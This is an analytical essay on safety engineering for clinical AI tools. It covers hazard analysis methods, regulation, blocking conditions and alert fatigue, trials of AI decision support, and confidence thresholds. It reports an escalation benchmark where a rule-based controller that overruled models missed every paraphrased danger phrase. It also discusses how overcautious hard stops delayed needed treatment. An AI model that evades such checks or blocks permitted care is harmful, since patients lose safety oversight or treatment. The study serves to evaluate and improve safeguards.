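Suppose the assistant drafts a renewal at 9 a.m., when the record shows normal kidney function. The laboratory adds a worse result at noon, and the doctor signs the draft at 4 p.m. The assistant read the record correctly, the laboratory reported on time, and the doctor signed a draft that looked sound. Someone checking each step for faults could easily miss the problem, but asking the question about timing reveals it. The developer could fix it by having the software check the record again when the doctor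 signs.

A mistaken belief can have the same effect. The developer may leave out a kidney check because doctors are supposed to do one, while the doctors skip it because they think the assistant has already done it.

*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) applies STPA to the interaction between clinicians and software that helps them diagnose disease from images. It identifies five hazards, 12 unsafe actions and 22 scenarios that could lead to a loss. The hazards include relying on the software too much, ignoring it altogether, and receiving unclear explanations from it. The paper derives six design guidelines from these findings and presents a prototype screen that shows how confident the model is and how well different explanations of its output agree.

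The analysis is easy to follow from hazard to design feature, so readers can check it. Some of the constraints are too vague to guide a developer, though. For example, "Clinician must not rely too heavily" on the system is not enough unless the team also specifies what the software will do about overreliance. The study also didn't test the prototype with clinicians.

Its evidence for the agreement score is weak as well. Hagiwara and colleagues ran a model on 40 images of moles and melanomas and compared two methods of highlighting the parts of an image that had influenced the result. They scored the overlap between the highlighted areas from 0 to 1 and treated anything up to 0.4 as low. The mean overlap was 0.13, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 (variance 0.01). Nearly every image would therefore trigger a warning, which would make the warning of little use to the clinician. In their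 illustrative case, an overlap of 0.363 prompts the clinician to look again at a confident diagnosis of melanoma, but that overlap is much higher than the mean in their own test. They acknowledge that explanations can agree and still reflect the same mistake.

*STPA Primer*, written to introduce the method, claims that STPA finds more causes than traditional techniques, many of them involving no failure at all. The renewal example shows why this is plausible. But FMEA takes the team through every part of the process, which makes it more likely that someone will ask whether the assistant can read scanned letters. FMEA also gives a ranking, however flawed, while STPA lists scenarios without indicating how common they are. And STPA finds only what its drawing includes. Hagiwara and colleagues deliberately left out poor data and faulty algorithms, so their 22 scenarios can't serve as a full safety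 analysis of the product.

The methods also differ less in practice than in theory. A good FMEA team can list "nobody checks the kidney result" as a failure of the signing step, and Nair's team found several problems of this kind. A fair comparison would have separate teams apply each method to the same clinical system, then check both lists against what goes wrong in use.

### What ISO 14971 and the EU AI Act require

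ISO 14971 (current edition 2019), the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, lets the manufacturer choose the method. The manufacturer must describe the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, identify hazards in both normal and fault conditions, and estimate how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be. It then compares each risk with criteria for what is acceptable.

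If a risk is too high, the manufacturer has to consider a safer design first, then protective measures, and warnings or training last. For the renewal assistant, the manufacturer would have to consider blocking the draft before adding an on-screen reminder for the doctor to check kidney function. The manufacturer must also judge the overall remaining risk and keep collecting information once the device is on the market.

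An FMEA alone is therefore unlikely to satisfy the standard, because a search for faults tends to miss hazards that arise in normal conditions. Hagiwara and colleagues criticise the standard for concentrating on risks that lead directly to patient harm and so giving too little attention to misplaced trust and misread explanations. Their criticism seems fairer as a complaint about missing guidance than about what the standard allows. Signing drafts without reading them is a foreseeable misuse by doctors, and a risk analysis that ignored it would be poor under the existing text.

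Article 9 of the EU AI Act imposes similar duties on providers of high-risk AI. They must run a risk-management process throughout the system's life and update it regularly. The process must cover known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, under intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must also cover risks that emerge from monitoring after release. Providers must test the system against measures and thresholds they set beforehand. A company that already manages risk under medical-device law can combine the two processes.

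These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that need outside certification under existing EU law, which includes most diagnostic software. Meanwhile, medical device manufacturers in Europe must manage risk under the device regulations, and ISO 14971 is the usual standard for doing so.

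Both texts limit the duty to what is "foreseeable", so a manufacturer doesn't break the rules merely because something unexpected happened. The protection this gives patients depends on how much a competent team can foresee.

### What teams miss

Shebl and colleagues tested this in two hospitals of an English National Health Service (NHS) trust, where separate teams had each done an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. A researcher shadowed pharmacists on the wards and confirmed that the teams had described the process correctly. The researchers then compared the teams' lists of possible failures with three years of incident reports from the trust's database. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 (59%) were of a type that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had thought of. The remaining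 two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body.

The scores were less accurate than the lists. The teams expected most of the failures they listed to recur at least once a month, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly thought they would recur about once a year. The teams also gave most of these failures a severity between 5 and 7, while staff recorded every incident as no harm or minor harm. Some of this gap must arise because staff don't report everything and teams are supposed to consider what could have happened. The 59% is also very uncertain because it is based on only 22 incidents. Still, these teams knew the drugs and the wards well, and their lists missed the most common reported failure.

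Omitted doses may have been hard to think of because the teams went through the process in order, asking how each action could go wrong. STPA might have caught them because it requires analysts to consider what happens if an action doesn't take place. A checklist with the same question for every step of an FMEA would be a simpler fix.

Language models could help teams by suggesting failures they have missed. Nair and colleagues tried this on the Radiation Planning Assistant, a web-based tool that outlines organs and tumours on a scan and plans the radiation. Experts had already found 68 possible failures in one type of cervical cancer plan and 290 in the wider workflow, using two FMEAs. Physicists, quality engineers and software developers then prompted four language models for failures missing from those lists. The models suggested 190. The team removed 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and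 67 as duplicates, which left 79 new ones.

Most of the 79 were minor, with an average RPN of 36. Three exceeded 125, the limit for high risk from an earlier study, and all three were about people:

- users skip the quality checks because they believe the software has done them (8 × 5 × 9 = 360)
- each person assumes that somebody else is responsible (8 × 4 × 8 = 256)
- nobody has the job of checking the outlines (6 × 4 × 8 = 192)

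Two groups of users in South Africa found these risks credible, though they said that their own division of duties made them unlikely.

This is good evidence that the expert lists were incomplete, but weaker evidence that language models were needed to extend them. The participants had at least three years' experience with the tool and guided the models through repeated prompts. More discussion without a model might have produced some of the same ideas, and the study had no comparison group to show how many. The top result is also close to one from an earlier FMEA, which listed missing quality checks but attributed them to excessive trust in the plan.

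The models were poor at ranking failures. Their average severity score was 7.3 and their average RPN was 110, compared with 4.1 and 36 from the experts. The experts may be wrong, since the antibiotic teams' scores matched reported incidents so badly. But a team that accepted the models' scores would have had far more "high-risk" failures to deal with and less idea which to address first.

Running the software on real records can reveal failures that neither people nor language models would suggest. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) tested an AI system this way in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, on a task close to the renewal example. A language model read patients' coded records, looked for problems with their medicines and proposed what to do. An experienced clinician then judged its output for 277 patients, chosen to cover a wide range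 of complexity.

The headline results looked excellent. The system flagged all 206 patients who had a problem and correctly cleared 59 of the 71 who didn't. But it got everything right, including the proposed action, for only 130 of the 277 (46.9%). The researchers counted 178 failures in 148 patients. Only 25 of these (14%) were factual errors, such as stating that a heart drug contained an opioid. The other 153 (86%) were failures to apply knowledge to the patient's situation:

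- In 51 cases, the system was overconfident and acted without getting information it needed.
- In 49, it applied a standard guideline that didn't suit the patient. It advised restarting four heart medicines for a frail 80-year-old woman who had stopped them nine months earlier.
- In 30, it misunderstood how British health care works. One patient was taking ramipril tablets of 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg together, because no single tablet contains the intended 3.75 mg. The system called this a duplicate and advised stopping one.
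- In 23, it chose a reasonable goal but an unsafe way to reach it, such as stopping a drug at once when the patient needed to reduce the dose gradually.

A developer who expected hallucinations and gave the model a reliable drug reference would have prevented at most 14% of these failures. Any British pharmacist could have explained the two ramipril tablets, but probably wouldn't have thought to warn a developer about them. Normand and colleagues developed their categories by reviewing the output, so their study shows which failures a test can reveal, but not whether a team would have predicted them.

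The clinician judged that 48.3% of the failures would have caused no harm if someone had followed the advice without review, and 43.5% only mild harm. Another 7.5% would have caused moderate harm, and one failure, advice to stop a heart-rhythm drug immediately, could have caused severe harm.

These figures depend on the judgement of one clinician, who saw the system's answers while assessing each patient. This probably made the system look better than it was. When the researchers ran it ten times per patient, its answers varied enough that they would have expected about 88% agreement on whether a problem existed. The clinician agreed in 95.7% of cases, which suggests that seeing the system's answer made the clinician more likely to agree with it. Because the answers vary, running the system once per patient will also miss some failures that another run would reveal.

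The system also had no access to doctors' free-text notes, which might have explained why the 80-year-old had stopped her medicines. Fuller records could eliminate some of its errors and introduce new ones.

Coleman and Pencina are therefore only partly right about what testing before release can do. Old records revealed all these failures without putting any patient at risk, but they can't show future drift or how doctors will behave once they have the drafts in front of them.

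### Whether an incomplete list is good enough

No team can prove that its list is complete. Hagiwara and colleagues concede this about all hazard analyses, although they also claim that theirs covers the full space of relevant interaction failures. The problem is worse for language models, because they accept any text and can answer in endless ways. A critic could add that a signed and scored list may do harm by giving hospital staff a false sense of safety.

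The usual reply is that a list need not be complete as long as somebody keeps revising it. Di Palma, Scendoni and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating enterprise risk management to address AI‐related risks in healthcare*, say that FMECA assumes some errors are inevitable, and they pair it with incident reports, which can supply new entries. Mercolli and colleagues also describe repeating the analysis until the risk is acceptable. The antibiotic study gives this approach some support. The teams did not list omitted doses, but the hospital's database contained seven of them, so anyone who compared the analysis with the database would have found the gap.

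This works well for failures that somebody notices and that do little damage the first few times, but badly for silent failures, which nobody reports, and for severe ones, because the list improves only after a patient has been harmed.

Testing reduces this problem less than one might expect. If a failure doesn't appear in $n$ independent test cases, its true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at the usual 95% confidence level. (At that rate, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1 - 3/n)^n$, or about 5%.) Suppose the renewal team checks 1,000 old requests and never sees the assistant prescribe a drug the patient is allergic to. The true rate could still be 3 in 1,000, or three such prescriptions a week. To be fairly sure that it happens less than once a month, the team would need about 13,000 requests without a case. Clinicians would have to check many of these by hand, unless ordinary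 software could recognise the error.

A better answer to the critic is to design safeguards that don't depend on knowing the cause. The renewal team may have thought only of kidney results in scanned letters. If the software blocks every prescription that lacks a recent and acceptable kidney result, it will also stop requests where the result went missing between two computer systems or nobody ordered the test. STPA's practice of starting from the hazard is particularly useful here, because one constraint can cover many causes the team didn't list. The constraint doesn't protect against hazards the team missed. If the team never considered drugs that the liver clears, even a perfect kidney check will let those prescriptions through.

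The doctor's review is meant to catch some of the remaining failures, but it can catch unforeseen ones only if doctors notice errors that nobody has told them to look for. Revising the list also has a drawback, because each new entry is a reason to add another block or warning, and more blocks will probably mean more false stops.

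## Do blocking conditions prevent more harm than they cause?

A block that catches unsafe prescriptions will also delay some safe ones, and a patient who runs out of tablets can come to harm too. Whether the block is worth having depends on how many safe and unsafe requests it stops and how bad each mistake would be. It also depends on how doctors respond, since they may dismiss the block without reading it or give up on a drug the patient needs. A developer can estimate these counts from old records, but needs a trial to find out how doctors respond.

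### What triggers a block and what it does

Most blocking conditions for clinical AI have one of five triggers. For the renewal assistant, they might look like this:

| Trigger | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or conflicting input | The record has no recent kidney test, or gives two different doses | Ask for the missing fact |
| Patient outside the intended use | The patient is a child, and the developer tested the assistant only on adults | Pass the request to a doctor |
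| Red-flag symptom | The patient's message mentions chest pain | Escalate immediately |
| Forbidden action | The assistant tries to increase a dose | Hard stop |
| Failed check of the output | The draft names a drug that isn't on the patient's list | Hard stop, or a soft stop if the doctor may have just added the drug |

A hard stop suits an action the assistant should never take, because it needs no exceptions. A soft stop allows exceptions but works only if the doctor reads it. Asking for a missing fact often takes the least work, since ordinary software can send the patient a form for a blood test without involving a doctor.

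Asking a question is the wrong response to an emergency, though. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026), language models chose between answering, asking for clarification, abstaining and escalating. One model asked for clarification in 70% of the cases where it should have escalated. Another received a request to renew levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, followed by a message about palpitations, tremor and weight loss. It recognised these as signs of too much thyroid hormone but still only asked for clarification. Developers therefore have to specify the response to each trigger as well as the trigger.

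Checks of the output are probably the hardest to specify, because an answer can be unsafe in so many ways. Ozkan (2026), in *MedFailBench*, sorts unsafe answers into six types:

- failing to send a patient for urgent care
- changing a dose without the facts needed to do so safely
- reassuring a patient who still has warning signs
- inventing or overstating evidence
- turning general guidance into detailed instructions
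- relying on a source that needs checking

Ozkan also rates the severity of each case from 1 (awkward wording) to 5 (unsafe advice or false reassurance). A developer could use the list to look for gaps in its blocking conditions, and the ratings to decide which failures should trigger a hard stop. The 44 cases are all synthetic and only one clinician reviewed them, so they can't show how often real systems fail in each way.

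### When a block is worth it

Suppose a request has a probability $p$ of being unsafe, and missing an unsafe request is $r$ times as bad as stopping a safe one. Letting the request through has an expected cost of $rp$. Blocking it has an expected cost of $1-p$, the probability that the stop was unnecessary. Blocking is therefore better when $rp > 1-p$, which means

$$p > \frac{1}{1+r}$$

If failing to block an unsafe request is five times as bad as blocking a safe one, the system should block any request with more than a 1 in 6 chance of being unsafe. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 in 100.

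Zheng and colleagues also use a ratio of 5:1, but their threshold is 1/4 instead of 1/6 because their scoring rewards correct decisions. A system gains one point for each correct decision, loses one for an unnecessary escalation, and loses five for missing a necessary one. If $p$ is the probability that escalation is necessary, the expected score is $p-(1-p) = 2p-1$ for escalating and $(1-p)-5p = 1-6p$ for not escalating, so escalating is better when $p > 1/4$.

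The threshold moves because each mistake now also loses the point that a correct decision would have earned. A missed escalation scores six points lower than a correct decision and an unnecessary escalation scores two points lower, so the effective ratio is 3:1. To keep the threshold at 1/6 under this scoring, a missed escalation would have to lose nine points. Both scoring methods are legitimate, but a hospital that asks for a system tuned "at 5:1" could get one that escalates less often than it expected.

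Developers rarely know $p$ for each request, so they may find it easier to test a trigger on old requests and count its mistakes. Suppose the renewal team tests a trigger based on kidney results, and it stops 18 of the 20 unsafe requests and 49 of the 980 safe ones.

| | Unsafe requests missed | Safe requests stopped | Cost at 5:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 20 | 0 | 20 × 5 = 100 |
| Trigger | 2 | 49 | 2 × 5 + 49 = 59 |

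The trigger prevents 18 missed stops and adds 49 false ones, so it does more good than harm only if a missed stop is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a false one ($49/18 \approx 2.7$). At 3:1, the effective ratio in Zheng and colleagues' scoring, the trigger would lower the weighted error total only from 60 to 55.

A trigger that is worthwhile overall can still include stops that aren't. Of the 67 requests this one stops, 18 are unsafe (27%), which is well above 1 in 6. But suppose 30 of the 67 are from patients whose kidney test is only a month overdue, and one of those 30 is unsafe. Letting these 30 through would add one missed stop and remove 29 false ones, which lowers the weighted error total from 59 to 35. The team should examine the stops in groups before accepting or rejecting the whole trigger.

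The calculation also assumes that every unsafe request the trigger misses ends in an unsafe prescription. If doctors would have caught half of the unsafe requests anyway, the harm without the trigger is only 50. With the trigger, the harm is 54: 5 from the one unsafe request that still gets through and 49 from the false stops. At 5:1, the trigger then does slightly more harm than good. The case for any block therefore depends partly on how often doctors catch such errors.

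Whether a blocking condition prevents more harm than it causes also depends heavily on how common the danger is. In Zheng and colleagues' test set, 100 of the 320 episodes (31%) required escalation. This is above their 25% threshold, so a system that escalated every episode without reading it would score better than one that never escalated. Only 2% of the renewal requests are unsafe. If missing an unsafe request counts five times as much as stopping a safe one, stopping every request would give a harm score of 980, compared with 100 for stopping none.

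$r$ is usually the weakest part of the calculation. Zheng and colleagues say that their ratios don't estimate clinical harm or staffing costs, and a single ratio can't suit every prescription. A false stop might mean only a phone call for a patient with a month of tablets left, but it could lead to a seizure for someone about to run out of epilepsy medicine. A hospital can reduce the harm from false stops by letting a pharmacist supply a few days' tablets while the patient waits for a blood test, provided a few more doses would be safe. This may do more good than making the trigger slightly more accurate.

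### The warfarin trial

People can underestimate the risk of false stops before they happen. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial of a block that looked so useful that the university's ethics board questioned whether it was right to withhold it from a control group. The board later ended the trial early because the block might be causing harm.

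The blocked order combined warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. The Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania already had pharmacists phone doctors who ordered the two drugs together, but some doctors went ahead anyway. Starting in August 2006, Strom's team randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians at two hospitals to this standard practice or to an alert that blocked the order.

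The alert was nearly a hard stop. A doctor could get past it by phoning the pharmacist or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. Doctors used the second option for only seven alerts.

The block changed what doctors ordered. Doctors in the alert group did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%). In the control group, where the software only recorded when an alert would have appeared, the figure was 20 of 148 (13.5%). But four patients in the alert group had treatment delayed or left out. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it as preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The board stopped the trial after six months, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system.

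This evidence leaves it unclear whether hard stops are dangerous. The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. But the researchers had not established how many bleeds the alert prevented, and Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether its benefits outweighed its harms. The alerts in the intervention group involved only 52 patients. If the block kept 25 of them from taking both drugs, and one in 50 patients who take both has a serious bleed, it would have prevented an average of half a serious bleed. It is not obvious that this benefit outweighs four delays in necessary treatment.

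The measure of success was also a poor measure of safety. If a doctor abandoned an antibiotic that the patient urgently needed, or waited an hour and reordered it, either action would have counted as a desired response. Anyone testing a block should at least check whether the patients whose orders it stopped got the treatment they needed.

In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom says hard stops should be used "extremely judiciously", where there is no alternative. His example is prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. This fits the threshold well because the danger is likely and severe, and hardly any stops would be false. The warfarin combination was usually a bad idea, but some patients needed both drugs, and a rule that called it "completely prohibited" except in urgent need made it harder for them to get treatment.

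### Soft stops and alert fatigue

A soft stop would have let those patients' doctors continue, but doctors very often dismiss soft stops. In studies of routine practice, clinicians overrode between 49% and 100% of medication alerts, and in two studies of drug interaction alerts, they overrode 88% and 89%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), a meta-analysis, also describes prescribers as overriding most interaction alerts.

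Even good doctors can have a high override rate. If the renewal trigger produced 67 warnings a week and 18 were justified, a perfect doctor would heed those 18 and dismiss the other 49, for an override rate of 73%. The danger is *alert fatigue*, in which people who see too many irrelevant warnings start ignoring relevant ones too. Doctors who dismiss only unjustified warnings and doctors with alert fatigue can have similar override rates but very different patient outcomes.

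Suppose the hospital makes the renewal trigger a soft stop and doctors dismiss 90% of the warnings, whether or not they are justified. They would act on about two of the 18 justified warnings. At 5:1, the weekly harm would be about 96, compared with 100 with no trigger and 59 with a hard stop. If doctors instead heeded 90% of the justified warnings and dismissed 90% of the unjustified ones, the harm would be about 24. A soft stop is therefore the best option if doctors have the time and ability to tell which warnings are justified, but it is close to useless if they dismiss warnings indiscriminately.

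It's difficult to say whether blocking conditions typically prevent more harm than they cause. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) found no consistent measure of alert fatigue across studies of interaction alerts. Interaction checks are common in prescribing software, but *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a systematic review of studies up to the end of 2024, describes their effect on patient outcomes as unproven.

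According to O'Sullivan and colleagues, common remedies include restricting alerts to serious interactions and using the patient's laboratory results. For a drug that the kidneys clear, the renewal assistant could warn only if the patient's kidney function is low or unknown. This should remove many false stops, but the warnings would then depend on the quality of the record. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, a pilot trial of alerts for newer anticoagulants, used kidney function to judge the dose. Incomplete data caused false alerts in 16 of 243 cases (6.6%), which seems tolerable if the other alerts are useful.

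A hard stop can also become less effective over time. In the warfarin trial, the proportion of desired responses from doctors was highest in the first three months and then steadily declined. A short pilot may therefore overestimate how well a block will work after a few years.

### Graded warnings in Kenyan clinics

The most detailed evidence on blocks that use a language model comes from Penda Health, a group of clinics in Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, reverses the roles in the renewal example, because the clinician makes the decisions and the AI checks them. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works. Whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The model replies with a colour, a reason and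 a suggested action:

- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the clinician can ignore.
- Red means a serious safety concern and appears as a pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

Even red is a soft stop, because the clinician can acknowledge the warning and change nothing.

Much of Penda's work went into reducing false stops. Early versions showed red whenever parts of the patient's history were missing. These alerts were reasonable, but avoiding them would have required too drastic a change in how clinicians took notes, so Penda relaxed the threshold. It kept red for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, because clinicians can't safely choose tests or diagnose without them. Penda set these thresholds by putting examples of red, yellow and green cases in the model's instructions.

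The timing of the check also mattered. Penda first considered running it when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. Checking earlier caused a different problem in testing. When a clinician acknowledged one red warning while still writing the next section, the software checked the unfinished section and produced another red warning. The engineers had to stop acknowledgements from triggering new checks.

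Penda randomly assigned clinicians within each clinic to work with or without the tool, and Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits across the two groups. Physicians reviewed the notes from a sample of visits without knowing which group each visit belonged to. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

Most of this benefit appeared only after Penda worked to get clinicians to act on the warnings. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red warning, counting warnings that the control group's software recorded but did not show. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and told each of them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% for clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% for the others. During the first month, before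 this effort, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and could have been due to chance.

Reviewers found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red warning about treatment, twice the 34% found in visits that ended in green. A clinician who took green as clearance would still have missed many errors. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about the same whatever the colour, so a red warning was little help in finding mistakes.

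Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. Based on Korom and colleagues' figures, clinicians would have to use the tool in about 14 visits to prevent one treatment error, which adds roughly 48 minutes of work. That is probably a good use of time if the error would have hurt someone, but less clearly so if the error was minor and the clinic was crowded. The tool also prevented some diagnostic errors during the same visits, so 48 minutes overestimates the extra time per error prevented.

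The size of the benefit is uncertain. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The reviewers judged written notes, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write longer ones, so part of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. Reviewers of the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the tool group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients gave no answer.

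A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the tool benefited patients. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the tool, but the 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 is compatible with a substantial benefit, no effect or a slight harm. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

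Bad warnings don't seem to explain this result. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in only 42. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and did not follow it in 232. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284 cases. Clinicians may have ignored advice that would have helped, although even appropriate advice makes no difference to a patient who would have recovered anyway.

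The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, which suggests that the tool need not slow clinicians much. Experts attributed no serious adverse events in the trial to the tool. These results suggest that it is a quick, low-risk check, but they do not prove that it prevents harm.

Some benefits might not appear in a 14-day measure. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard an abnormal sound in an infant's chest. She credits AI Consult with helping her catch a possible heart defect she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. If she had sent the child home, the consequences could have taken months to appear. One case can't establish how often this happens, but a trial that followed such patients for longer could measure it.

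Evidence from other AI tools is more limited. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) found 11 comparative studies in a search that ended in June 2025, too early to include either Penda study. Only two of the 11 had specified safety outcomes in advance, and none reported how often clinicians overrode the AI. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether a tool failed because its warnings were poor or because clinicians ignored them.

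### Testing whether a system escalates

At Penda, a clinician was always there to act on a warning. An assistant that drafts a renewal by itself has to recognise when to hand the case over, and Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark to test this. They wrote 40 scenarios by hand, covering notes, evidence searches, messages to patients and telephone triage. Each scenario had two wordings and five versions: one with complete information, one with a fact missing, one with an outdated summary, one with conflicting information or a patient playing down worrying findings, and one in which a warning sign arrived after the request. They kept 320 of the resulting 400 episodes for the final test.

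The five models tested often did well on the complete versions and badly on the altered ones. One of the smallest chose an acceptable action in 91% of complete episodes but in none of those with a conflict. Even when instructed to check for missing, outdated and conflicting information, the models missed between 32% and 97% of the escalations they should have made. Two scored worse than a system that escalated everything. The instruction also made one model worse, because it began asking questions in cases it would previously have escalated.

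Zheng and colleagues then added a controller, a simple program that could overrule the model. It searched the text for phrases that suggested conflicting or missing information or a dangerous symptom, and gave each a weight. It also used the model's stated confidence, although this added no consistent benefit. If the total was high enough, the controller escalated the case. If the total was in a middle range, the controller changed any decision to answer into a request for clarification.

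With the controller, the models missed only 12–24% of the necessary escalations, but they also escalated 7–17% of the cases that did not need it. For the strongest model, adding the controller caught 8 more of the 100 necessary escalations and produced 12 more unnecessary ones. This improved the model's score when a missed escalation counted five times as much as an unnecessary one, but lowered it when the two counted equally.

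False escalations would be a bigger problem where danger is rare. If the controller performed at the same rates on the 1,000 renewal requests, the version with the fewest false escalations would catch about 15 of the 20 unsafe requests and stop about 71 safe ones. If missing one unsafe request counts as much as stopping five safe ones, the total harm would be about 95, compared with 100 for no trigger. The version that missed the fewest escalations would catch nearly 18 unsafe requests but stop about 165 safe ones, for a total harm of about 177. A controller that does well on a benchmark full of emergencies can therefore still do harm in routine work.

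The more serious weakness was that the controller recognised only the wording its developers had anticipated. Zheng and colleagues took 30 phrases that triggered it and replaced each with one that meant nearly the same thing. Its recall, the share of phrases it detected, fell from 1.00 to 0.00. It recognised "shortness of breath" but not "dyspnea", the medical term for it, and "not stated" but not "unspecified". It also raised a false alarm for "pharmacy, lot number", because the phrase contains "arm" and, later, "numb".

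Zheng and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by choosing paraphrases that would avoid the rules. Even so, the result means the controller's good performance on the benchmark probably depended on its developers having known the scenarios. A method that compared phrases by meaning did better, detecting nine of the ten paraphrased danger signs, six of the ten conflicts and three of the ten cases of missing information. Zheng and colleagues did not test how many false alarms this method would cause on ordinary text.

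The models were small, with 1.7 to 9.7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and none was a leading commercial model, so their rates of missed escalation shouldn't be applied to the most capable systems of 2026. One of the study's authors also decided alone which actions were correct, and no clinician checked those decisions. The paraphrase result depends less on model size because it concerns the controller's rules, which a hospital could also use with a much stronger model.

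The renewal assistant's kidney check can avoid this problem because laboratory systems usually store a result as a number with a date, which ordinary software can read without interpreting prose. Recognising danger in a patient's message is harder because patients describe the same symptom in many ways. A language model can do this better than a list of phrases, but it will also raise false alarms and miss some real dangers. When it flags a message, sending it promptly to a nurse or doctor would be safer than cancelling the renewal, because the patient may need both urgent attention and the tablets.

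## Can a model tell when it should stop?

A team can write a blocking condition only for a danger someone has thought of. Low model confidence could in principle flag other dangers too, because an unusual patient may lower the model's confidence even if no rule mentions that kind of patient. This works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. The language models tested so far show this pattern weakly, and some hardly show it at all.

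### Answering only above a threshold

In *selective prediction*, a model answers only when its confidence is above a set threshold, and otherwise abstains. For a risk score or an image reader, confidence is usually the probability the model assigns to its answer. For a language model, developers can use the probabilities of the words it produces, ask it to rate its own confidence, or run it several times and see how often the answers agree.

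A higher threshold means that the model answers fewer cases, but it should make fewer errors in the ones it does answer. Suppose the renewal assistant would make 40 wrong decisions if it handled all 1,000 weekly requests (the numbers are again invented):

| Confidence threshold | Requests decided | Wrong decisions | Error rate | Requests passed to a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 40 | 4.0% | 0 |
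| 80% | 900 | 18 | 2.0% | 100 |
| 90% | 700 | 7 | 1.0% | 300 |
| 99% | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 600 |

The returns from passing more requests to the doctor diminish quickly. The first 100 include 22 that the assistant would have got wrong, the next 200 include 11, and the next 300 include only 5. If a wrong decision is five times as bad as an unnecessary handover, the 1 in 6 cutoff for blocking applies here too, so the hospital should choose the 80% threshold. If a wrong decision is 99 times as bad, even the 99% threshold is worthwhile.

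Two wrong decisions remain at the strictest threshold because the assistant was highly confident in them. This can easily happen when the assistant doesn't have the relevant fact, such as the kidney result in a scanned letter, because the rest of the record may still look complete and reassuring.

### Calibration and ranking

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. Calibration lets a hospital translate confidence into an expected error rate, but a calibrated model may still be unable to separate its errors from its correct answers.

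Suppose the assistant reports 96% confidence on each of 1,000 requests and gets 960 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but a threshold is useless because it will either let every request through or stop them all. Now suppose it reports 99.9% for every correct decision and 99% for every wrong one. It is poorly calibrated, since it is always wrong when it reports 99%, but a threshold of 99.5% would stop all the wrong decisions and none of the correct ones.

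Developers can often improve calibration by rescaling the model's confidence scores. For example, if the model was right in only 90% of past cases where it reported 99% confidence, they can change 99% to 90%. Rescaling normally leaves the cases in the same order of confidence, so it can't help a model that doesn't reliably give its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones.

An assistant that is well calibrated on average can also be overconfident for one group of patients. Suppose it reports 90% confidence in its answers to 1,000 requests, 800 for patients with healthy kidneys and 200 for patients with kidney disease. It gets 760 of the first group right (95%) and 140 of the second (70%). That makes 900 out of 1,000, so it looks calibrated. But its error rate is six times as high for patients with kidney disease, who are also the most vulnerable to drug poisoning. The developer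 will discover this only by checking the two groups separately.

### Conformal prediction

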